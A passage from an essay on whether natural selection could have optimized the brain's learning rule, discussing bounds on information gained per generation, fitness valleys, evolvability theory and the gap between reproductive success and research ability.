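This further weakens Haldane's argument, because the death of one forgetful bird removes worse alleles at hundreds of sites. De Vladar and Barton (2011) note in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* that sexual reproduction is much more efficient than asexual reproduction at fixing good combinations of genes when only individuals above some threshold breed. Experiments have also found fast change in fruit flies, which adapted genetically from one season to the next.

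The breeder's equation is reliable only over short periods. Heritability changes as alleles approach fixation, and a trait stops responding to selection once a further increase would harm the animal as much as it helps. For example, a bird with a larger memory may need more food to run its brain.

Standing variation is most useful for tuning quantities that already differ between individuals. In a brain, these could include the number of neurons, the strength of curiosity, the length of childhood and how much a synapse strengthens after a burst of activity. Selection can quickly adjust all of them at the same time.

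Standing variation is much less useful for building something new out of parts that depend on one another. Suppose a better learning rule needed neurons that send an error signal back to the synapses responsible, and synapses that detect the signal and change in the right direction. If no animal had any of this, selection would have no variation to act on. Standing variation could supply the parts only if they already existed and were useful for something else, or at least did little harm. Otherwise, new mutations would have to arise and spread one after another.

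Selection is slow, but it has had millions of generations to tune the brain's existing learning rule. Its slowness is therefore a poor reason to expect large gains from better settings of that rule, and a better reason to expect them from a rule with parts the brain lacks.

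## How much searching evolution did in total

Even a slow search can test many designs if it tests enough of them at once. Animals have had nervous systems for roughly 600 million years. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today, along with perhaps a hundred times as many nematodes, most of which are tiny worms. These animals differ slightly in their genes, and whether each one breeds depends partly on how well its nervous system works. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. They also point out that evolution already had a realistic environment, whereas engineers who want to test a design in one have to build or simulate it.

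### Counting the computation

One way to measure this search is to estimate the computing power needed to rerun it. Shulman and Bostrom assume that all 10¹⁹ insects have a fruit fly's brain, with 10⁵ neurons, and multiply by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a neuron for one second takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations with a very simple model. It could take as few as one if the model lumps neurons together, or about 10¹⁰ if it includes fine electrical detail. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer would also have to run a billion times faster than real time. They give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, although the factors they list put the lower end nearer 10³⁴. At 10³⁴ operations per second, the year-long simulation would take about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations.

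*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). It reaches a similar total for evolution with a shorter calculation. It assumes that our average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, whose nervous system does perhaps 10⁴ operations per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at a time, the total is 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10⁴¹ operations over 10¹⁶ seconds. By this estimate, training AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II, took less computation than one second of evolution.

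Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that this total leaves out the environment, which a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate. One critic estimates that simulating the whole Earth would take 10⁴⁵ operations, and another estimates 10⁶⁰ for a simulation detailed down to molecules. Both figures come from *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review by Ahuja and Schmidt. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much realism is necessary, since an environment designed to reward reasoning would probably produce intelligence with less computation than a copy of nature.

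Ahuja and Schmidt also estimated an upper limit on the total from the energy Earth receives from the sun. They got 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations at the efficiency of a human body and 6 × 10⁴⁰ at that of a human brain. These limits look too low. Cotra estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and it uses about 20 watts. At that efficiency, 600 million years of sunlight would power about 10⁴⁷ operations, so Ahuja and Schmidt presumably counted only a small part of the sunlight.

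All of these totals measure the computation needed to rerun evolution, which is a poor guide to how much selection optimized the brain's design. A nematode that does 10⁴ operations per second for twelve days does about 10¹⁰ in its life, but selection acts only on how many offspring it leaves, and luck has a large effect on that number. Cotra thinks a designed search could use much less computation, because food and space determine how many animals there are, and that number is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. They think avoiding such waste might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and see no good way to narrow that range.

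### One bit per generation

A better measure is how much information selection put into the genome. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one option out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. As de Vladar and Barton explain, the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out in 1961 that Haldane's cost of selection, the number of selective deaths it takes to fix an allele, matches the information gained by fixing it. If one individual in 1,000 carries an allele in an asexual population, fixing it takes selective deaths equal to about 6.9 times the population and gains about 10 bits. Each bit therefore requires deaths equal to about 70% of the population. If selection kills 10% in each generation, the population gains one bit roughly every seven generations.

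In 1995 Robert Worden derived a limit that he intended to cover sexual species too, and he defends it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). He counts information in visible traits, so a species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit. If each pair has N offspring and the population is stable, selection can at most determine which two of the N survive, which is log₂(N/2) bits per generation. That is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. The limit applies to the whole species, whatever its size, and the bits are shared among the brain, immunity, limbs and everything else.

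Worden estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations since complex eyes appeared. If each generation added a tenth of a bit to the brain's design, the design contains at most about 10 million bits, or a little over a megabyte, which would be very little for 10⁴¹ operations to produce. The human brain has been growing rapidly for only about two million years, or 80,000 generations at 25 years each. Even at a full bit per generation, those generations would have added less than 1% to the total. Worden concludes that the human brain mostly has more circuits than other primates' brains, not different ones.

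### Thousands of bits per generation

In 1999, the physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer, which Worden describes and rejects. In MacKay's model, a genome has G sites, each with a good or a bad version, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the less fit half dies. If 10,000 sites are set at random, individuals have an average of 5,000 good versions, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half average about 5,040, and so do their offspring.

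Without sex, descendants of the best individuals soon take over, and further gains depend on new mutations. After that, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With sex, mixing the parents' genes restores most of the variation, so the next generation can gain almost 40 more good versions. The gain grows with the square root of the number of sites, G, so a genome with 100 million sites would gain about 4,000 per generation.

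The disagreement is partly about what to count. One generation of MacKay's process raises the frequency of the good version at each site from 50% to only 50.4%. If information is the reduction in our uncertainty about a genome, the 10,000 sites together have gained about half a bit, not 40. But the gains accumulate, and if genes mix freely and the population is large enough not to lose good versions by chance, the whole population will have the good version at all 10,000 sites after about 200 generations. That is an average of 50 bits per generation, whereas Worden's limit would allow one.

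Worden replies that adding up the effects of genes is absurdly unrealistic. A protein does not fold a little better for each correct letter in its gene, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails, so fitness is at least a product of the enzymes' effects. The enzyme example is a weak objection, though, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, so MacKay's argument still works if each enzyme can be slightly better or worse.

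MacKay's result fails when parts are useless without one another. Worden considers a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and evolves in ten stages. If each stage starts in one individual in sixteen and gives its carriers 2% more offspring, it spreads to half the population in about 130 generations. The whole organ then takes about 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation, not counting the wait for mutations. This assumes that the stages must follow one another, but a sexual population can make independent improvements at the same time. MacKay's model is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast selection can tune an existing learning rule, and Worden's example is a reasonable guide to how fast it can build one whose new parts depend on each other.

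### How much a genome can hold

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, used Worden's limit to calculate how much useful information a genome can keep despite mutations. A mildly harmful mutation spreads to more animals than a severe one before selection removes it, so each harmful mutation causes about one death on average, regardless of severity. Every useful letter of DNA therefore needs about the same amount of selection to maintain. Assuming one bit of selection per generation and one copying error per 100 million letters, Yudkowsky calculated that mammals could maintain at most 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes.

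His own simulation gave a different result, and he advised readers not to cite the calculation. Yudkowsky explains the mistake in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*. Even if removing a mutation takes one death, the same death can remove many others, because the animals with the largest number of harmful mutations are the most likely to die. De Vladar and Barton give the corrected limits. If μ is the mutation rate per site, asexual populations can maintain about 1/μ sites and sexual ones up to 1/μ². At a rate of 10⁻⁸, these are 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ sites, and the 3 billion letters of the human genome fall between them. The higher limit assumes that genes mix freely and that selection always removes the least fit, so real species probably fall well short of it.

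Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) prove a more general bound in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They imagine running evolution many times, with and without selection, and define information as how much selection changes the distribution of outcomes. A site where selection always produces the same letter holds two bits, because there are four possible letters. The information gained per generation is at most the number of parents, counting each parent once per offspring, times a measure of how much fitness varies. If 10,000 offspring each have two parents, and all the parents come from the fitter half of the population, the bound is 20,000 bits.

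So no general law limits sexual species to about one bit per generation. But 20,000 bits is only an upper limit, and some of this information describes the exact mix of genes in the population rather than what any one animal inherits. Hledík and colleagues also find that, for a given amount of variation in fitness, selection gains the most information when it acts weakly on each site. This favours traits that many genes affect slightly, which probably include learning.

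### Measuring what selection has created

It is also hard to tell how much information selection has put into a genome. One method is to compare versions of a protein and see how little each position varies. *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (Adami, 2011) did this for a stretch of 57 amino acids in rodents and primates. The score would be 57 if only one amino acid appeared at each position. It was 25.3 in rodents and 25.4 in primates, a negligible difference after about 100 million years of separate evolution.

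However, a lack of variation can overstate how much information selection has created. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, show this with a model genome of 5 million letters that starts out random. If each letter affects fitness independently, selection changes about 75% of them and finds the best possible genome. If the effect of every letter depends on all the others, evolution stops after about 17 helpful mutations. Any single change is then harmful, so selection preserves every letter, and counting preserved letters would suggest 10 million bits of information. Yet selection has changed only about one letter in 300,000, and the rest are as random as they were at the start.

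Peck and Waxman propose a measure called reproductive information. Suppose we know how fit every possible type of organism would be in some place. Reproductive information is how much less uncertain we become about what lives there when we also take natural selection into account. Their warning about preserved genetic letters is the important part for learning. If the genes for synapses hardly differ between species, we can infer that most single changes to them do harm, but not that many different designs competed and selection kept the best.

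Real genomes fall between these extremes. Peck and Waxman report that selection preserves at least 7% of human DNA, or about 210 million letters. This is twice Yudkowsky's bound, but for the same reason we cannot use it to measure how much of the design came from selection.

### What a larger population adds

The benefit of searching a larger population grows much more slowly than the population itself. If a breeder picks the best of 1,000 animals to start the next generation, the choice contains at most about 10 bits of information. Picking the best of a million raises that limit to only about 20 bits. The trait itself also improves slowly. If it is normally distributed, the best of 1,000 animals is typically 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million is 4.9 above.

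Natural selection usually leaves many survivors, and sex can combine their good alleles, so log₂(N) bits is not a strict limit for a whole population. But a larger population adds little to the strength of selection, because the share of animals that survive depends on family size. In MacKay's model, the fitter half average about 0.8 standard deviations above the population mean, whether the population is a thousand or a billion.

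Much of selection acts on traits other than learning. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of immune systems and parasites, which endlessly evolve in response to each other. They add that where most animals die young, the benefits of learning have less time to outweigh the energy it uses and the slower growth it causes.

Most of the animals in Cotra's total also contributed nothing to human genes. Useful mutations do not spread between species that don't interbreed, and at any given time only one species, or a few that interbred, was ancestral to us. If that species had 10 billion members out of 10²¹ animals, only one animal in 100 billion took part in the search that produced our genes. The rest could affect that search only as predators, prey or competitors.

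### Old synapses and large populations

Large populations are good at the kind of search that refines an existing part. At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ per site, and with two copies of the genome in each animal, a particular one-letter change arises about 200 times per generation in a population of 10 billion. Almost every possible one-letter change therefore occurs in every generation.

In a population of 10,000, by contrast, the average wait for a copy that will spread to everyone is 250,000 generations if the change brings 1% more offspring. Such a copy would have had only about a 27% chance of arising and starting to spread during the 80,000 generations of rapid human brain growth. The effective size of the large population might be only 10 million, which would reduce each copy's chance of spreading to everyone to 0.002%. Even so, a successful copy would arise about every 250 generations.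 The drift barrier would also be a thousand times lower than in a population with an effective size of 10,000, so selection could act on advantages that much smaller.

The basic machinery of synapses is old. Neurons in worms, flies and people use many of the same kinds of protein to send and receive signals, which suggests that all three inherited these proteins from a common ancestor more than 500 million years ago. Our ancestors at that time were probably small animals with large populations, though nobody knows how large. If so, selection had far better conditions for tuning how a synapse strengthens or weakens than for tuning anything that appeared only in humans.

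Later ancestors with smaller populations would have lost some of this tuning, but slowly. A letter whose effect is too small for selection to act on changes at about the mutation rate, so about 1% of such letters would change in a million generations. If generations averaged two years and the population was always small, about 40% would have changed in the 100 million years since our ancestors separated from those of rodents. The true share is probably lower, since many of these ancestors may have had larger populations. Each change would also have done very little harm.

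A more serious doubt is whether the learning rules that worked for those early animals also suit a human brain. A rule for changing synapses might work very well in a worm with a few hundred neurons but poorly in a network with billions. Selection could have adjusted the rule as brains grew, but it would have done so in later and probably smaller populations.

Large populations also help much less when an improvement needs several changes at once. In a population of 10 billion, two particular changes arise together in the same copy of the genome about once every 500,000 generations. Three arise together about once every 50 trillion generations, far longer than life has existed. Such combinations can evolve sooner if the early changes do little harm and survive until the others arise. Otherwise, each additional simultaneous change requires a population 100 million times larger to keep the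 wait the same.

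## Why selection cannot redesign from scratch

Natural selection can only modify existing animals, even in a population large enough to produce every possible one-letter mutation. Computer scientists call this kind of process local search. It starts with one design, moves to a neighbouring design that scores higher, and repeats until no neighbour is better. Engineers can instead start from scratch and spend years on a prototype that works less well than the old product. *Stupidity of Evolution* (Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor) concludes that evolution "can only access a very limited area in the design space". How limited it is depends on the intermediate designs between existing ones and better ones.

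### Crossing a fitness valley

Suppose a synapse would work better if one mutation slightly changed the shape of its chemical messenger and another changed the receptor to match. Animals with both mutations have 1% more offspring than the original type, but those with the new messenger and the old receptor have 1% fewer. Biologists call this dip in fitness a fitness valley. In a large population, the harmful first mutation will almost never spread to every animal. But it may survive for a while in a few animals, and one of their descendants may acquire the second mutation.

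Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculate how long this takes. If δ is the cost of the first mutation, s the advantage of having both, N the population size, and μ₀ and μ₁ the two mutation rates, the average wait in generations is about

δ / (N μ₀ μ₁ s).

With a million animals, mutation rates of 10⁻⁸, and δ and s both at 1%, the first mutation arises about once every 100 generations. Its carriers decline by 1% per generation, so each new line contains about 100 animals in total before it dies out. Each of these animals has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the second mutation, and an animal with both has about a 1% chance of founding a line that takes over. (This chance is s rather than 2s because family sizes vary more in this model.) The average wait is therefore 10 billion generations, compared with 10,000 for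 a single mutation with the same 1% advantage.

The depth of a fitness valley affects the wait much more than its width. Each further harmful step multiplies the wait by δ/μ, which is a million in this example. Harmless steps add far less. If the first mutation lowered fitness by well under 0.002%, the wait would fall to about 10 million generations, and in a large enough population, requiring a third mutation would make the wait only about 32 times longer.

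These formulas are for asexual populations, but they are still a fair guide for two changes within one gene, which sexual reproduction rarely separates. In that case, a population of 10 billion could cross the valley in about a million generations. But the genes for a messenger and its receptor are often on different chromosomes, and sexual reproduction then breaks up the pair much faster than a 1% advantage can spread it. *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010) gives an example with a population of 100 million, in which a little recombination reduces the crossing time to about a twentieth of the asexual value, while frequent recombination raises it to about 200 times that value. For deep valleys, the time grows exponentially with population size.

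Large populations can therefore be bad at this, even though they are good at refining existing parts. Park (2010) found another disadvantage in a model with three sites. Larger asexual populations were more likely to take the path with the biggest immediate gain, which may lead to a poor local optimum.

Sewall Wright, who introduced the fitness landscape in 1932, thought that drift and migration were crucial for populations to cross fitness valleys. In a group of 100 animals, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1% spreads to the whole group more than half as often as a neutral one. In a group of 1,000, it does so about 0.05% as often. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* confirms that splitting a population into groups can speed up valley crossing. This works when the valleys are shallow or the groups are so small that they risk dying out.

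### Tinkering with old parts

In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the biologist François Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer, who makes do with whatever is lying around, rather than an engineer, who obtains materials to suit a plan. Lungs, for example, began as part of the gullet in fish that swallowed air. Neuroscientists have since abandoned Jacob's picture of the human brain as a new cortex on top of an old emotional system, which he likened to a jet engine on a horse cart. They rejected it because other vertebrates have counterparts of both parts and both kept evolving.

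Tinkering leads to path dependence, in which a lineage's earlier designs limit which later ones it can reach. The standard example is the giraffe's recurrent laryngeal nerve, which connects the brain to the voice box but on the left side first loops under the main artery from the heart. The corresponding nerve in fish runs directly to the gills, behind one of the gill arteries. As the ancestors of mammals evolved necks and their hearts moved down into the chest, the artery pulled the nerve down too. Each extra millimetre did little harm, while a direct route would have required a different arrangement in the embryo. Fewer than one person in a hundred has a direct nerve on the right side, and nearly all of them also have a misplaced artery.

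The retina is a less convincing example than Yudkowsky suggests. Its light-sensitive cells use a lot of energy and constantly renew their pigment. Facing backwards puts them against a layer of cells that recycles the pigment, close to a rich blood supply. Kristian Franze and colleagues found in 2007 that long cells in the guinea pig retina carry light through the nerve layers, much as optical fibres do. The blind spot is still a defect, and octopuses, whose light-sensitive cells face forwards, don't have one. But dismissing the whole layout as a mistake would mean missing its benefits, and the same could happen with a learning rule that nobody fully understands.

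The recurrent laryngeal nerve shows that selection can leave a flaw in place for hundreds of millions of years if no small change removes it. It is much weaker evidence that such flaws do much harm. Giraffes swallow and breathe well, and if the nerve's detour often killed them, selection for any way around it would have been much stronger. Lists of bad designs are also an unrepresentative sample of anatomy, because people compile them by looking for flaws.

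A learning rule also differs from the nerve's route because selection can adjust the rule's chemistry gradually. The two are most alike if the rest of the brain depends on the existing rule, as the nerve's route depends on the artery. A mutation that changed how every synapse strengthens would then disrupt all the circuits that selection had tuned to the old rule, so there would be a deep fitness valley between the old rule and a better one. Path dependence would matter less if few designs could work at all, a possibility that *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* raises for life in general.

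### Whether the mind is a kluge

The psychologist Gary Marcus applied the argument to the mind in *Kluge* (2008). His main example of a kluge, a clumsy solution that works, is human memory. A computer stores each item at a known address and can fetch it exactly, but people rely on cues and context, so they mix up similar events and forget where they parked. Marcus blames many errors of belief and choice on this kind of memory.

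In 1991, John Anderson and Lael Schooler gave a reason to doubt that forgetting is a flaw. They examined newspaper headlines, speech to children and email, and found that the chance of a word coming up again falls over time in much the same way as human memory does. Forgetting in this pattern keeps the information a person is most likely to need the easiest to recall. Retrieval by cue is also not obviously worse than retrieval by address. Attention in today's language models finds information largely by its content, although engineers were free to build something else.

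Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths generalised this defence in 2020, arguing that many apparent errors come from shortcuts that make good use of limited time and computation. But selection would have had to find those shortcuts. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* argues that evolving a mind with the right shortcuts built in is computationally intractable, whereas selecting for general problem-solving ability is not. (Results of this kind usually assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.) On this view, evolution is more likely to produce a good general learner with some imperfect habits than a set of perfect shortcuts.

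Marcus's examples are therefore poor evidence about the learning rule. They concern what adults remember and believe, which also depends on their brains' initial wiring and their experience, so an adult with a very good learning rule could still forget where the car is.

### Evolution as a restricted form of learning

*Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) proposes a mathematical theory of what selection can and cannot produce. An organism has to approximate an ideal function, such as a rule for whether to make a protein given which of n other proteins are present. It gains a point in each situation where it responds correctly and loses one where it doesn't. Each generation produces a limited number of mutants, and selection can favor an improvement only if it shows up in a limited number of experiences. A class of functions is evolvable if a population can get close to any member of the class, from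 any starting point, with polynomial resources, meaning that the population size and the number of generations grow no faster than some fixed power of n and of the accuracy required.

In this theory, selection responds only to the total score, whereas a learner can also examine individual cases. Suppose there are 50 switches, and the right response depends on whether an odd number of switches in some hidden subset are on. If all settings are equally common, every wrong subset gives the right response exactly half the time, so a nearly correct guess scores no better than one that is far off. Selection would have to search about 10¹⁵ subsets without any guidance from the scores. A learner who saw about 60 individual cases could almost certainly find the subset by solving equations.

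Valiant's proof that such functions cannot evolve needs no unproven assumption about computation. He regards them as biologically unnatural, though, and shows that some more familiar functions can evolve. For example, a response that requires several conditions to hold at once can evolve, again if all settings are equally common. He also proves that functions that check whether enough conditions hold cannot evolve, but this proof applies only if organisms represent the functions in one particular form. It also assumes that NP ≠ RP, which means roughly that random choices do not make every problem with easily checked solutions easy to solve.

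Vitaly Feldman's 2008 theorem, which *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains, shows that the functions that can evolve in Valiant's original model are exactly those a learner could find by asking only how well each guess correlates with the ideal. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) shows that evolution can do more if responses vary by degree and performance drops disproportionately more for larger errors. For a known mix of situations, it can then reach anything a learner could learn from averages over examples, without performance ever having to fall along the way. Most known learning algorithms can work from such averages.

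Feldman's results also need no unproven assumption, and they make the restriction look much milder than the switches do. But a polynomial number of generations can still be far more than a lineage has had. The theory also concerns functions that evolution produces directly. A brain encounters individual cases during its lifetime, so evolution might produce a learner for a task that selection could not solve itself. Whether a much better learning rule is evolvable in Valiant's sense is still open.

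### Mountains that are mazes

Artem Kaznatcheev's *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) challenges the common assumption among biologists that populations at least reach a local optimum. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* describes the paper as turning the mountain into a maze.

*Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) analyzes a model in which each site's effect on fitness depends on K other sites. It proves that if K is at least 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. This proof needs no unproven assumption about computation, but it assumes that the landscape never changes and that the population takes one uphill mutation at a time. A broader result also covers sex, drift and any other process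 that a computer could simulate in polynomial time. It assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a local optimum for every problem of this general kind, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. If that hypothesis is false, the assumptions that Valiant and Kaznatcheev make could still hold, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential without being polynomial.

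Even simple interactions between sites can make selection extremely slow. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) link groups of eight sites in a chain and prove that every uphill path from one starting point is exponentially long. An algorithm that knows how the sites interact can find the best design in polynomial time, so an engineer who understood such a system could succeed where selection would make little progress. Selection does well on other landscapes. If each site's best version does not depend on the other sites, an uphill path through 1,000 sites takes at most 1,000 steps. If the interactions form a branching tree, it takes at most 500,500.

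Nobody knows which kind of fitness landscape the genes for learning form. Mathematicians construct the hard landscapes deliberately, and such landscapes may be rare in nature. Kaznatcheev points out that laboratory populations of the bacterium *E. coli* were still improving after more than 50,000 generations in constant conditions, which fits a slow climb, although the gains had become small. An animal that has not reached a local optimum could still improve, but this alone doesn't show that a very different design would be much better.

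### Ways round a valley

A genome has millions of sites, so it offers many more ways around a valley than a two-dimensional picture of hills and valleys suggests. In Kaznatcheev's example, mutations A and B are each harmful alone, but a population can first acquire a third mutation, C, which makes both helpful, and then lose C once it has A and B. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, report that with enough sites, a landscape can have a single peak even though almost every pair of sites forms a valley. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) finds that a single valley crossing can make a random landscape highly accessible.

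In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Andrei Papkou and colleagues measured more than 260,000 versions of a bacterial enzyme and found 514 fitness peaks, with many uphill paths to the highest ones. But these versions differed at only a few positions in one gene. Having many dimensions doesn't guarantee a long uphill path either. If fitness were completely random, an uphill walk among 1,000 sites would typically end after about eight steps. Detours around fitness valleys make moderate changes much easier than a simple picture of the landscape suggests, but a large redesign would need a long series of intermediate learning rules that all work.

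Gene duplication can remove a fitness valley because one copy keeps doing the old job while the other is free to change. In *Synaptic scaffold evolution generated components of vertebrate cognitive complexity* (2013), Jess Nithianantharajah and colleagues studied four related synapse-protein genes that arose by duplication early in vertebrate evolution. Mice without one of these genes could not learn simple associations, while the loss of two others had opposite effects on more complex learning. Different parts of the brain also use different rules for changing synapses, so evolution did not have to change every circuit at once. Duplication is the best reason to think that selection could make substantial changes to learning. But each duplicate starts as a copy of an existing part, and a mechanism that needs several new parts working together still has to avoid reducing fitness while it is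 incomplete.

Selection can also change which variations arise. In *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, Richard Watson gives the example of an animal that would benefit from being taller. If its front and back legs vary separately, a mutation that lengthens one pair may leave it worse off. If past selection has linked them, a single mutation can lengthen all four. Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that gene networks store such links much as neural networks store what they have learned. Gene networks should therefore also do well on new problems that resemble old ones. But this may not help evolution find a radically different learning rule, if that rule resembles nothing selection has rewarded before.

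Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Paul Rainey found strong evidence that selection can improve the supply of useful mutations in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025). Their bacteria had to switch repeatedly between making cellulose and not making it, and lineages that failed died out and were replaced by successful ones. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated about 10,000 times as often as normal, which let it turn cellulose production on and off quickly. But the bacteria became better at returning to two states they had already been in, which is very different from finding a new design.

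Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart explain in *The Plausibility of Life* (2005) that when a mutation lengthens a bone, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit it, so the animal doesn't need a separate mutation for each. Learning can likewise adapt the brain to the effects of a mutation. In 2007 Gerald Jacobs and colleagues gave mice a gene for a human light-sensitive pigment, and some of the females learned to distinguish colours that look the same to ordinary mice. Their brains could use the new signals without any further genetic change.

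This flexibility helps selection add senses, enlarge brain regions and alter bodies. But it depends on core processes that have hardly changed for hundreds of millions of years. Kirschner and Gerhart argue that these processes are hard to change because so much else relies on them. If the basic learning rule is one of them, it has made large changes to the rest of the animal easier but has become harder to replace.

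## Reproductive success and research ability as different targets

Even a perfect optimizer will produce poor researchers if it optimizes for something else. Proving theorems did not help early humans raise more children, so research ability could rise only as far as it correlated with reproductive success. That would leave room for improvement even if selection had been fast and able to redesign brains without constraint.

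### How far one trait carries another

A result called the Robertson–Price identity makes this argument exact. As Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, explain, selection changes the average of a trait in each generation by

Δz = cov(A, w).

Here Δz is the change in the trait's average, w is an individual's relative fitness, and A is the part of the trait that offspring inherit predictably. The covariance is positive if individuals with a higher A tend to leave more offspring. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* notes that the formula leaves out drift and genes that get into more than their fair share of eggs or sperm. The breeder's equation is the special case in which the trait itself causes all the differences in fitness.

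Hajduk and colleagues studied 26 years of records on 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, a small Australian bird. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive their first weeks out of the nest, and weight was partly inherited, so the breeder's equation predicts heavier birds over time. But the genetic covariance between weight and survival was indistinguishable from zero. Weight and survival tended to be high in the same years and the same parts of the season, probably because conditions were good. Similarly, even if clever hominids raised more children, cleverness would have evolved only if some genes contributed to both.

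Suppose people differ in social ability (reading other people's intentions) and in abstract reasoning, each with a heritability of 0.5. An extra standard deviation of social ability brings 5% more offspring, while an extra standard deviation of abstract reasoning brings only 0.1% more. If different genes affect the two, selection raises social ability by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 standard deviations per generation and abstract reasoning by 0.0005, so gaining a full standard deviation takes 40 generations for social ability and 2,000 for abstract reasoning. If the genetic correlation between them is 0.5, selection on social ability raises abstract reasoning by a further 0.0125 standard deviations per generation, which cuts the 2,000 generations to about 77.

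Abstract reasoning stops improving as a by-product of social ability once reading intentions any better would lower fitness as much as raise it. After that, selection favors abstract reasoning only for its own 0.1% advantage, however much better it could still become. Some improvements would not spread even that slowly. If a mutation made people twice as good at algebra but gave them only 0.001% more offspring, its advantage would be well below the drift barrier for an effective population size of 10,000.

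Yudkowsky illustrates the loose link between intellect and fitness with the mathematician John von Neumann, reputedly the cleverest person of his time, who had one child. One family proves little, but Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, studied 409,629 British people and found that those with genetic scores predicting more education and higher earnings tend to have slightly fewer children. The pattern reverses among older parents.

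Over a longer period the trend went the other way. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people and found that a genetic score that predicts intelligence-test results today rose over 10,000 years by 0.74 standard deviations of that score, mostly before 2,000 years ago. They warn that nobody knows which trait selection favoured. Such tests would have meant nothing in societies without writing, and many of the same alleles are associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. The two studies suggest that the covariance can change sign when people's way of life changes, so selection did not steadily favour research ability.

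Von Neumann is better evidence of what was biologically possible. His brain was not visibly much larger than average, yet he was far more productive than most scientists. Human genes and a human upbringing can therefore produce someone much better at research than the typical person, without any new organ. This doesn't show that he had a better learning rule, since he may have had unusual memory, motivation or luck in how his brain developed.

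### Multiplication and chess

By Yudkowsky's rough count, a brain does about 10¹⁶ operations per second, yet most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. A pocket calculator can, with a tiny fraction of that computing power. This shows that the brain can be extremely inefficient at a task that never affected our ancestors' survival. It is much weaker evidence of how well the brain learns, because a calculator doesn't learn. General learners may simply be bad at arithmetic. Nouha Dziri and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4, then one of the best language models, got only about 59% of three-digit multiplications right without a calculator, even though engineers had designed its learning algorithm.

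Chess is a fairer comparison because people can become very good at it. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, considered perhaps two moves per second and still won games against IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions per second (Yudkowsky gives a figure ten times higher). He apparently used brain areas that evolved for other purposes, such as vision, to recognise patterns on the board. But a later program, Deep Rybka 3, played far better than Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations per second, less than a millionth of the brain's total.

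Rybka's programmers gave it much of what they and others knew about chess, whereas Kasparov had to learn the game. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone and beat the best conventional program, but only after playing about 44 million games against itself. Very few people play even a thousandth as many in a lifetime. The chess programs show how much computation a brain wastes on an unfamiliar task. But Kasparov needed far less experience than AlphaZero, and the amount of experience needed reflects the quality of a learning rule more closely than the amount of computation does.

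### What selection favoured in hominids

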